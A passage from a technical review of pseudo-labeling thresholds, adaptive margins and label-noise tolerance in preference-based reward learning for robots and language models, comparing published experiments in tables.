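Xu and colleagues tested lower values on HelpSteer2, using the simulated users with more varied preferences. Accuracy varied by 0.30 points across thresholds of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. A threshold of 0.5, which labels nearly every response, scored 0.19 points below their usual setting of 0.6. Both differences are smaller than the standard deviation between runs of the main experiment, which was about 0.4 points. The learning rate had a much larger effect, with accuracy differing by 2.75 points between rates of 0.01 and 0.3.

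The threshold may have mattered so little because most fitted probabilities were near 0 or 1, in which case every threshold keeps nearly the same responses. Xu and colleagues don't report how many responses passed each threshold, so the sweep doesn't show whether this is the reason. The sweep also used labels for single responses, not pairs.

Outside preference learning, *You can't handle the (dirty) truth* (2024) found that a moderate threshold worked better. Its rule accepts a pseudo-label only when confidence is high and aleatoric uncertainty (ambiguity in the data itself) is low. On synthetic data, a confidence threshold of 0.8 with an adaptive uncertainty limit beat both a stricter setting (confidence 0.9, uncertainty limit 0.1) and a looser one (confidence 0.5, uncertainty limit 0.2).

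The moderate setting also produced the most accurate pseudo-labels. The strictest rule should give the most accurate labels from any one model, so the moderate setting may have led to better models during training. But the three settings differed in both limits, and only the moderate one adapted to the data, so the result is weak evidence for 0.8 in particular.

### Why a robot's reward model reaches 0.99 so easily

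A robot's reward model adds up its scores over a clip. PEBBLE, the algorithm Park and colleagues build on, uses 50-step clips, so an average advantage of 0.092 per step gives a margin of 4.60 and a confidence of 0.99. Park and colleagues label 60-step clips before cropping them, so they reach the same confidence with an average advantage of only 0.077 per step, on a scale from −1 to 1.

Confidence therefore depends on clip length. An advantage of 0.05 per step gives a confidence of 0.73 for 20 steps, 0.92 for 50 and 0.993 for 100. A threshold that suits one clip length may be far too strict or too loose for another.

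Errors also add up. Successive states look alike, so errors don't cancel out as much as they would if they were independent from step to step. A network that scores a posture 0.1 too high will probably do so for as long as the robot holds it. Over 60 steps, that error alone gives a margin of 6 and a confidence of 99.8%. This is a good reason to distrust high confidence in robotics, though a slightly larger error would pass even a threshold of 0.999.

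Reward models for language models usually score the whole response once, and He and colleagues measured confidence by the probability of a single letter. Neither score is summed over steps, so fewer pairs reach extreme values. In the first round with their Llama model, 8% of unlabeled pairs passed a threshold of 0.8, and a threshold of 0.99 would have kept even fewer.

### Labels, retraining and the measure of success

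The source of the labels probably matters as much as the scores. Park and colleagues' scripted teacher makes no mistakes, so a model that fits its choices well can approach certainty on nearly every pair. Human labelers disagree with one another, and if random errors make 15% of their labels wrong, a well-calibrated model can be at most 85% confident. A threshold of 0.8 would still keep some pairs, but 0.9 would discard them all. Real disagreement is uneven, so some pairs will pass a higher threshold, but a cutoff of 0.99 makes little sense for questions that people often disagree on.

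Liu and colleagues' settings fit this explanation. Their confidence threshold is 0.85 for the movement tasks, where people made the comparisons, and 0.95 for the robot-hand tasks, where the true reward determined them. The tasks also differ in other ways, so the source of the labels may not be why the thresholds differ. But both thresholds show that robotics doesn't by itself require a threshold of 0.99.

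Liu and colleagues can also use a lower threshold because they add an agreement test. Ensembles take little compute in robotics, where Park and colleagues' reward model has three layers of 256 units, or roughly 100,000 parameters. Training three copies of an 8-billion-parameter model takes far more, so language-model developers often have to rely on a single model's confidence. That is a reason for a stricter threshold, so the compute needed for ensembles can't explain why thresholds are looser in language models.

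A more plausible reason is how often the labels change. Park and colleagues recompute pseudo-labels at every gradient step, and the reward model receives new queries in 10 to 200 sessions per run. A pair that fails the threshold can pass later, so a strict threshold often just delays its use. But a wrong label that passes can reinforce itself, because training on it raises the model's confidence and helps the same label pass again. He and colleagues fix the labels for an entire round and run only three rounds, so they have fewer chances to use a pair they drop, and low coverage does more harm.

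The fields also measure success differently. Robotics papers report the reward or success rate of the trained policy, while He and colleagues mainly report accuracy on RewardBench. Accuracy counts every pair equally, so misranking two similar responses lowers the score as much as misranking two very different ones. In robotics, misranking two clips with nearly equal true rewards may barely affect the policy. Discarding near-ties should therefore do less harm in robotics, except in tasks such as handling objects, where a small difference in movement can decide whether the robot succeeds.

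These explanations remain untested because none of the papers uses the same range of thresholds in both fields or varies these factors one at a time.

### Small-margin pairs when someone else labels them

A pair that is a poor choice for self-labeling can be a very good one to label by other means. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They trained it with DPO on 10,000 examples, then had it write eight responses to each of 20,000 new prompts. They used the model's own margins to choose which pairs to label, and PairRM supplied the labels in place of human annotators.

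Eight responses to a prompt form 28 possible pairs. Yang and colleagues got a better policy by labeling the pair with the smallest margin for each prompt than by labeling a random pair, and they got the worst policy by labeling the pair with the largest margin. The order was the same when they selected pairs across the whole dataset. Adding the 5,000 smallest-margin pairs to the other 15,000 improved the policy significantly, while adding the 5,000 largest-margin pairs to the other 15,000 made it significantly worse. They suggest that the model overfits pairs it is already confident about.

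Self-labeling would have failed here because the model's own rankings matched PairRM's choice on only 54–55% of the pairs in two sets with small margins. If the model had labeled those pairs itself, 45–46% of the labels would have been wrong, and right and wrong labels would have nearly canceled out. PairRM's labels are correct by definition in this experiment, so their average push toward the better response would be about ten times as large. In two sets with large margins, the model's rankings matched PairRM's choice on 61–63% of the pairs. Selecting for large margins would have raised accuracy, but more than a third of the pseudo-labels would still have been wrong.

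With 5,000 labeled pairs in each of three rounds, the policy trained on small-margin pairs kept improving, while the one trained on random pairs improved for one or two rounds and then declined. Using more of the labels early also helped slightly. Starting with 15,000 prompts and reducing the number to 10,000 and then 5,000 gave a win rate of 13.5% according to GPT-4, compared with 12.1% for the reverse order. The difference was smaller when PairRM was the judge, at 19.4% against 19.1%.

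People might not label these pairs as well as PairRM did. Yang and colleagues assume that every pair costs the same to label, but acknowledge that some are harder than others. They also describe work in which William Muldrew and colleagues (2024) favor pairs with large margins when training starts from a base model with very few labels, on the grounds that those pairs give larger gradients.

Yang and colleagues measured the margin with the policy itself, whereas the experiments in which pairs with large score gaps made the best DPO training data used an outside judge or reward model, so the results don't necessarily conflict. The policy can score two responses almost equally when the annotator clearly prefers one. Training on such a pair teaches the policy a distinction it has missed, and the label is likely to be reliable. A developer with a small annotation budget could therefore have people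 label the small-margin pairs and pseudo-label only the large-margin ones.

### Thresholds that adapt

Park, He, Liu, Xu and their colleagues all keep the confidence threshold fixed during a run, so more pairs pass as the model grows more confident. One alternative is to accept a fixed share of the pairs in every round, such as the most confident 20%. This prevents a sudden jump in the number of pseudo-labels, but it also accepts 20% of the pairs while the model is still poor. Another is to reset the threshold in each round using held-out human labels, but those labels then can't be used for training.

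Xu and colleagues keep the confidence rule but let the required score change. For each user, they find the score at which a response is as likely to be preferred as rejected, and they recompute it after every pass through the training data. The pseudo-label loss pushes scores away from that point instead of away from zero.

How much a strict threshold hurts training also depends on what happens to the rejected pairs. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* allows any threshold from 0.5 up to, but not including, 1. It drops rejected pairs only from the outer loss, which trains a separate network on the consistency of the policy's judgments, and keeps them in the rest of training.

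### Margins that adapt

An adaptive margin changes how strongly a pair affects training without changing which pairs pass the threshold. With the loss −log σ(Δ − μ), where μ is the extra margin, the gradient with respect to Δ has magnitude 1 − σ(Δ − μ). Subtracting μ divides the odds of the preferred label by e^μ. Among self-labeled pairs that pass, the gradient is largest at the threshold, where μ = 1 raises it from 0.01 to 0.027 for a threshold of 0.99, and from 0.2 to 0.40 for a threshold of 0.8. An extra margin can therefore restore some of the learning that a strict threshold prevents.

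Researchers disagree about which pairs should get the larger margin. Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *APLOT*, give it to pairs that are hard to tell apart. They compare each preferred response with the rejected responses in the same training batch and compute a cost,

γ·similarity + (1−γ)·(1 − σ(score difference)),

where γ balances the two terms. The cost is high when two responses have similar meanings and the model scores them about equally. Optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to match two groups, determines how much each comparison counts, and the weighted sum of the costs becomes the pair's margin. Li and colleagues report higher accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar data, as well as faster training.

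Their method assumes the labels are given. On pseudo-labels, it would put the most emphasis on the pairs whose labels are most likely to be wrong, so it suits the human-labeled pairs better.

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) gives larger margins to stronger preferences. An annotator judges which of two preference pairs has the stronger preference. The weaker pair's current margin then becomes μ for the stronger pair. The loss treats μ as a constant, because otherwise the model could reduce the loss by reversing the weaker preference.

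Chittepu and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to test two ways of choosing which preference pairs to compare with each other. They used scores from the UltraFeedback dataset to decide which pair had the stronger preference. The first method compares every pair with two weaker ones, so the model trains on all pairs about equally often. The second compares pairs at random. Because the model trains only on the stronger pair in each comparison, the second method uses a pair that is stronger than 80% of the others about four times as often as one that is stronger than 20%. This makes random comparison work like a gradual version of a margin cutoff.

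Equal representation gave the highest accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, about 8 points above the nearest baseline. The gain came from weak preferences, while accuracy on strong ones fell. Random comparison was less accurate overall but did better on strong preferences, and it was better for the quality of the model's own responses. Chittepu and colleagues warn that improving accuracy on weak preferences at the expense of strong ones can make those responses worse. A reward model that must rank similar responses may therefore need the small-margin pairs, while one that mainly guides a policy may do better with more weight on the clear pairs.

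### Published settings side by side

The table lists the settings used for the main results. For Xu and colleagues, the label budget is the number of labeled pairs per user in the training set, followed by the number per new user.

| Setting | Rule | Threshold | Label budget | Outcome measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robots, Park and colleagues | confidence on a pair of clips | 0.99 or 0.999 | 100 to 10,000 queries | task reward or success rate |
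| Robot movement, Liu and colleagues | mean confidence and agreement of three models | 0.85 | 100 pairs | normalized task score |
| Robot hand, Liu and colleagues | mean confidence and agreement of three models | 0.95 | 100 pairs | normalized task score |
| Language models, He and colleagues | confidence on a pair of responses | 0.8 | 0, 43,750 or 175,000 pairs | RewardBench accuracy |
| PersonalLLM, Xu and colleagues | fitted probability for a single response | 0.9 | 45 / 9 pairs | accuracy on new pairs |
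| HelpSteer2, Xu and colleagues | fitted probability for a single response | 0.6 | 50 / 10 pairs | accuracy on new pairs |
| Reddit summaries, Xu and colleagues | fitted probability for a single response | 0.8 | 100 or 150 / 50 pairs | accuracy on new pairs |
| Chatbot Arena, Xu and colleagues | fitted probability for a single response | 0.8 | 25 / 12 pairs | accuracy on new pairs |

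## How much label noise each rule tolerates

Researchers usually test noise tolerance by flipping a known share of the human labels at random and measuring how far accuracy or reward falls. A selection rule for pseudo-labels also has to handle a model's mistakes, which behave differently from random flips.

### Three sources of wrong labels

A random flip is a labeling error that occurs by chance, regardless of the pair's content, such as when an annotator clicks the wrong button.

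Structured human errors depend on the pair being compared. A person may judge a clip by its last second, or prefer one of two equally good responses. People also skip pairs in which neither robot does anything useful. Skipping changes which pairs the reward model learns from, though it doesn't add wrong labels.

Pseudo-label errors are systematic because the teacher model computes each label from the pair itself. It gives the same pair the same wrong label every time, and it tends to mislabel similar pairs in the same way.

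Random flips in the human labels can also cause pseudo-label errors, which may be why SURF, a thresholded method, did worse than PEBBLE when Cheng and colleagues flipped some of those labels.

### The price of random flips

Suppose many labels bear on the same question, such as whether people prefer shorter answers. Count each correct label as +1 and each wrong one as −1. If a share ε of n labels is wrong at random, the expected total is n·(1−2ε), while chance moves the total by at most about √n. The signal therefore stands out from chance in proportion to √n·(1−2ε). To keep that product constant as ε rises, n has to grow by a factor of

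1/(1−2ε)².

Chowdhury and colleagues prove the same factor for their corrected DPO loss.

| Share of labels flipped | Data needed, compared with correct labels | Correct labels that 10,000 noisy ones are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.56 times | 6,400 |
| 20% | 2.78 times | 3,600 |
| 30% | 6.25 times | 1,600 |
| 40% | 25 times | 400 |
| 45% | 100 times | 100 |
| 50% | no amount is enough | 0 |

The cost rises slowly at first and then very quickly. Going from no errors to 20% costs less than going from 20% to 30%.

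### Why more data doesn't fix a systematic error

No such formula holds for systematic errors. If a teacher always prefers the longer response, and the longer response is better in 80% of pairs, the teacher's error rate is 20%, and the formula would treat 10,000 of its pseudo-labels as equivalent to 3,600 correct ones. But all 2,000 errors fall on pairs where the shorter response is better, and none of those pairs has a correct label to offset them. Using 100,000 pseudo-labels produces 20,000 such errors and still no correct labels for those pairs, so more data only strengthens the student's preference for longer responses.

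The same happens in any group of similar pairs where more than half the labels are wrong, however low the overall error rate.

Human labels can correct the bias, but slowly, because the teacher is wrong on only a fifth of randomly chosen pairs. If every label has equal weight, the developer would need 10,000 human comparisons on such pairs just to cancel the 2,000 wrong pseudo-labels. The developer can reduce that number by lowering the weight on pseudo-labels or by asking people specifically about pairs in which the model prefers the longer response.

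The training loss doesn't reveal the problem either. When 20% of hard labels are random flips, a model can't bring its average loss below 0.50 without memorizing individual pairs. The length-biased labels follow a simple rule, so a student can fit all of them with a loss near zero. Searching for labels with unusually high loss, as RIME does, can catch many random flips but would miss these errors.

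### What flipped human labels can show about pseudo-labels

Experiments that flip labels at random show how errors in human labels affect the first teacher, and so the pseudo-labels that follow. They also show whether a network memorizes isolated errors. They are much less informative about the errors a teacher makes on its own, and they can overstate or understate the effect of those errors.

A well-calibrated teacher makes most of its errors on close pairs, where choosing the wrong response often matters little. Random flips are as likely to hit clear pairs as close ones, including pairs with one dangerous and one harmless response. A test that randomly flips 10% of labels may therefore overstate the harm from 10% wrong pseudo-labels. If the teacher is strongly biased, the same test understates the harm, because random errors partly cancel out and biased ones don't.

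A more direct test would corrupt the pseudo-labels themselves, once at random and once according to a feature such as length, at the same overall rate. The difference between the results would show how much a rule's tolerance depends on errors canceling out.

### Simulated human errors in robotics

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark built around a simulated teacher with adjustable faults. The teacher compares two clips using their true rewards. It skips the pair if both clips earn too little reward, and declares a tie if their totals are nearly equal. Otherwise it picks a winner with a Bradley–Terry probability, using one setting that controls how consistent its choices are and another that gives less weight to earlier timesteps. It then reverses its choice with probability ε.

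Each test changes one setting of an otherwise perfect teacher. The mistake-prone teacher has ε = 0.1. The inconsistent teacher chooses according to Bradley–Terry probabilities, so it is wrong 27% of the time when the two clips' total rewards differ by 1 and 5% of the time when they differ by 3. The shortsighted teacher multiplies the reward by 0.9 for each step back from the end of the clip, which gives the last 10 steps of a 50-step clip about 65% of the weight.

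A shortsighted teacher makes systematic errors. Suppose the first robot earns 0.1 more per step for 40 steps, and the second earns 0.2 more per step for the last 10. The first is better by 2 points in total, but the teacher scores the second higher by about 0.96. Repeating the query produces the same wrong answer.

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and PrefPPO, an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method, on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both methods learned fairly efficiently from the perfect teacher and from teachers that skipped pairs or declared ties, but often did poorly with the mistake-prone and inconsistent teachers. Label smoothing didn't help with the wrong labels.

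*Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) repeated these tests with ten runs per setting and printed the scores. Each score is the policy's reward or success rate divided by that of a policy trained on the true reward, averaged over training. It therefore reflects learning speed as well as the final result, and it can exceed 1. The table gives PEBBLE's scores. The paper's skipping teacher discards a random 10% of pairs, unlike B-Pref's.

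| Task and number of labels | Perfect | 10% wrong | 10% discarded | Ties declared | Shortsighted | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Cheetah, 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Quadruped, 2,000 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Button Press, 20,000 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

On Sweep Into, another robot-arm task, getting 10% of the 20,000 labels wrong cut the score from 0.53 to 0.26. Across tasks, the drop ranges from 0.05 on Cheetah to 0.39 on Quadruped. Most scores have standard deviations of 0.15 to 0.26 across runs, so only the larger differences are reliable.

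Discarding a tenth of the labels did not visibly lower the score on any of the four tasks, while getting a tenth of them wrong lowered every score. On Quadruped, even discarding half of the correct labels would have been much better than getting a tenth wrong, because PEBBLE scored 0.86 with 1,000 perfect labels. On Walker it would have been no better, since 500 perfect labels gave 0.74. These results support strict filtering where errors do a lot of harm, provided that the filter removes the errors.

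Declared ties score at least as high as perfect labels in all four rows. This slightly favors soft targets, because a target of 0.5 trains the reward model not to separate two clips that are nearly equal. The argument doesn't extend to the false ties that a reward model produces when it misses a real difference.

The results also allow a rough check of the 1/(1−2ε)² formula. With 10% errors, labels should be worth 64% as many correct ones.

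| Task | Labels with 10% wrong | Score | Perfect labels with a similar score | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 1,000 | 0.76 | 500 (0.74) | 640 |
| Walker | 500 | 0.61 | 250 (0.59) | 320 |
| Button Press | 10,000 | 0.47 | 5,000 (0.48) | 6,400 |
| Quadruped | 2,000 | 0.55 | 500 (0.56) | 1,280 |
| Quadruped | 1,000 | 0.53 | 250 (0.53) | 640 |

On Walker and Button Press, the errors did slightly more harm than predicted. On Quadruped, they did as much harm as losing three quarters of the labels. The formula assumes that training averages the labels, but a network can instead fit individual wrong ones. A flawed reward also changes the policy, which produces the clips for the next round of queries, so an early mistake can affect every later round.

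The way these methods choose queries may add to the problem. Lee and colleagues found that querying the pairs the model was most uncertain about produced more ties than random queries did, but led to better policies on Quadruped. A human teacher, unlike a perfect one, is also most likely to mislabel these close pairs.

### Pseudo-labels when the human labels are perfect

Metcalf and colleagues also ran SURF with a teacher that makes no mistakes, so any wrong labels in those runs are pseudo-labels. With 50 labels on Walker, SURF raised PEBBLE's score from 0.21 to 0.47. With 500 labels on Cheetah, it lowered the score from 0.86 to 0.56. Wrong pseudo-labels could explain the drop, but so could SURF's cropping, and we can't tell which from reward alone.

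With the perfect teacher, SURF averaged 0.55 and PEBBLE 0.46 over ten combinations of task and label budget. In a second average that includes teachers who make mistakes, choose inconsistently or declare ties, SURF scored 0.54 and PEBBLE 0.53. The two averages evidently cover different label budgets, since PEBBLE scores higher in the second, so they are only weak evidence that imperfect labels remove SURF's advantage. They are, however, consistent with the results of Cheng and colleagues.

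Another option is to learn from unlabeled behavior without assigning it preference labels. Metcalf and colleagues' method, REED, also trains the reward model to predict a representation of the robot's next state, which requires no preferences. With 500 labels on Walker, a tenth of them wrong, the two versions of REED scored 0.71 and 0.81, compared with 0.61 for PEBBLE. With 2,000 labels on Quadruped, one version raised the score from 0.55 to 0.70 and the other lowered it to 0.47. This approach can't add wrong preference labels, but it doesn't correct the wrong ones people supply.

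### Flipped labels in language-model data

Reward models for language seem to tolerate far more label noise. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) randomly flipped labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models of several sizes. The table shows how much of its best accuracy each model kept with 30% of the labels flipped.

| Model | Anthropic helpful and harmless | UltraFeedback | Chatbot Arena | SafeRLHF |
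|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

Shen and colleagues conclude that performance holds up until 30–40% of the labels are wrong, and report the same pattern on RewardBench. Measuring accuracy as a percentage of the model's best understates the loss, because guessing already gets half the pairs right. If a model's best accuracy is 70%, keeping 95% of that leaves 66.5%, a loss of about a sixth of its advantage over guessing. Keeping 78.9% leaves about 55%, a loss of about three quarters of that advantage.

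Dataset size explains part of the difference from robotics. By the formula, 30% flips reduce a dataset to 16% of its effective size. The four datasets contain between 30,000 and 200,000 pairs, so they would keep the equivalent of 4,800 to 32,000 correct labels, while a robot with 1,000 labels would keep 160. Shen and colleagues also found that 10–25% of the Anthropic data is enough for more than 95% of the full accuracy, depending on the model. These models should therefore keep roughly 95% of their accuracy with 30% flips. They kept 79–93%, so the flips again reduced accuracy more than the formula predicts.

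The amount of label noise a rule tolerates also depends on how success is measured. Halving every margin doesn't change accuracy, but it can change the policy, which is what robotics tests measure.

### What flatter confidence does to a threshold

As Shen and colleagues flipped more labels, the models' accuracy changed little but their confidence fell, with probabilities for the preferred response moving toward 0.5 in all four datasets and at every model size. This is expected of a model that learns the noisy labels accurately, because with 30% random flips, even a unanimous preference shows up in only 70% of the labels.

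A fixed confidence threshold therefore becomes stricter as the human labels get noisier. The table shows the thresholds needed to keep the same pairs, assuming the teacher learns the noisy probabilities exactly.

| Threshold with correct labels | With 10% flipped | With 20% flipped | With 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.70 |

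At 30% flips, a threshold of 0.8 would reject every pair if the model fit the noise exactly. Real models don't, so some pairs would still pass, but coverage should fall sharply. The rule would discard many correct pseudo-labels, because at this noise level a confidence of 0.68 corresponds to a true preference of 95%. Accepting a fixed share of the pairs, ranked by confidence, avoids this because random flips don't change the ranking.

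Soft targets keep the pairs, but they use probabilities that label noise has pulled toward 0.5. A pair with a true probability of 0.99 gets a target of about 0.70, which reduces its target margin in log-odds from 4.60 to 0.83. A developer who knows the flip rate can rescale the scores to correct for this.

Shen and colleagues also report that the expected calibration error of a model trained on UltraFeedback fell from 0.183 to 0.086 when 30% of the labels were flipped. This suggests that the original model was overconfident and that the noise partly corrected this. The result doesn't justify adding noise, because less confident predictions can be better calibrated without being more useful.

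Self-training on hard labels instead raises confidence, even when the pseudo-labels are wrong. A developer can therefore treat a fall in coverage as a possible sign of noisy human labels, but not a rise as evidence that the pseudo-labels are correct.

### PerSPL and the labels that carry no information

Xu and colleagues raised the share of flipped labels from 0 to 50% for simulated HelpSteer2 users with varied preferences. They compared PerSPL with their strongest baseline, MRM, which trains a reward model to adapt quickly to each user. Both methods became less accurate as the noise increased, but PerSPL stayed ahead throughout. Its lead grew from about 0.8 points with correct labels to 5.07 points with 40% flipped and 6.69 points with 50% flipped.

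At a flip rate of 0.5, accuracy averaged over many runs must be 50% for any method that treats the two sides of a pair alike and starts from random weights. Labels at that rate carry no information about what the user prefers, so any set of labels is as likely as the same set with every label reversed. Training on the reversed labels produces the reverse ranking, so a run with 60% accuracy is as likely as one with 40%. Pseudo-labels can't change this average, because they follow whichever ranking the model has already learned.

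So a real lead at 0.5 would have to come from information outside the labels. Both methods represent each response with the same frozen features, taken from a Skywork reward model already trained on human preferences. That model's scores pick the preferred response about 67% of the time for the more similar HelpSteer2 users. The features probably encode general quality, but a method still needs information about which end of that scale is good. If MRM or PerSPL gets that information from its starting point, its accuracy can stay above 50% without any useful labels.

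The reported lead could also be due to chance. When one feature dominates, random labels can push a model strongly toward either good or bad responses. If runs split evenly between 67% and 33% accuracy, the average of five runs would have a standard error of about 8 points, which is larger than the lead. The absolute accuracies also matter, since a lead of 57% to 50% would mean something different from a lead of 50% to 43%.

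PerSPL's lead at 0.4 is easier to interpret. By the formula, each training user's 50 labels are worth two correct ones, and a new user's 10 labels are worth less than half of one, so neither method can learn much about an individual. All 50 training users together supply the equivalent of 100 correct labels, so PerSPL's advantage probably comes from learning what users have in common without fitting the noise. Pseudo-labels may contribute, but the sweep doesn't include PerSPL without them.

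Xu and colleagues measured the separate effect of pseudo-labels at only one flip rate, 20%, where the pseudo-labels raised accuracy on the PersonalLLM data by 3.2 points. With that much noise, a calibrated teacher could never reach 0.9, the threshold used in their main PersonalLLM experiments. If the noise test used the same threshold, pseudo-labels must have passed it because the probabilities fitted to each user's few labels were too extreme. The threshold would then work mainly by selecting very high and very low scores, and the gain shows that this can still help under moderate random noise.

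### The tests side by side

The ranges in the table are not directly comparable limits, because the studies differ in tasks, baselines and measures. Most judge a rule by final accuracy or reward, which can't show how many pseudo-labels were wrong. Liu and colleagues counted the wrong labels but didn't add noise. The last column is marked "no pseudo-labels" where a study trained only on labels standing in for human labels.

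| Rule | Study | Kind of noise | Range tested | What happened | Pseudo-label errors measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | Shen and colleagues | random flips | 30% in the main comparison | reward models kept 79–95% of their best accuracy | no pseudo-labels |
| No selection (PEBBLE) | Metcalf and colleagues | random flips and structured human errors | 10% for flips | flips cut scores by 0.05 to 0.39 at the largest label budgets; shortsightedness did less harm | no pseudo-labels |
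| Confidence threshold (SURF) | Cheng and colleagues | random flips | up to 30% | worse than PEBBLE on all six tasks | no, task reward and success |
| Confidence threshold on single responses (PerSPL) | Xu and colleagues | random flips | 0–50% | ahead of MRM throughout, by 5.07 points at 40% | no, accuracy on new pairs |
| Ensemble agreement and confidence (LEASE) | Liu and colleagues | the model's own errors | none added | label accuracy rose from 85.4% to 87.4% | yes |
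| Soft targets with peer regularization (STRAPPER) | Kang and colleagues | random and structured human errors | several levels, one task | more stable than PEBBLE as noise increased | no, task reward |
| Label smoothing | Lee and colleagues | simulated human errors | 10% for flips | no useful effect | no pseudo-labels |
| Label smoothing, light | Cheng and colleagues | random flips | 30% | little or no benefit | no pseudo-labels |
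| Corrected loss (rDPO) | Chowdhury and colleagues | random flips | 40% | matched DPO with clean labels | no pseudo-labels |
| Filtering and flipping (RIME) | Cheng and colleagues | random flips | up to 30% | best or tied for best on all six tasks | no pseudo-labels |
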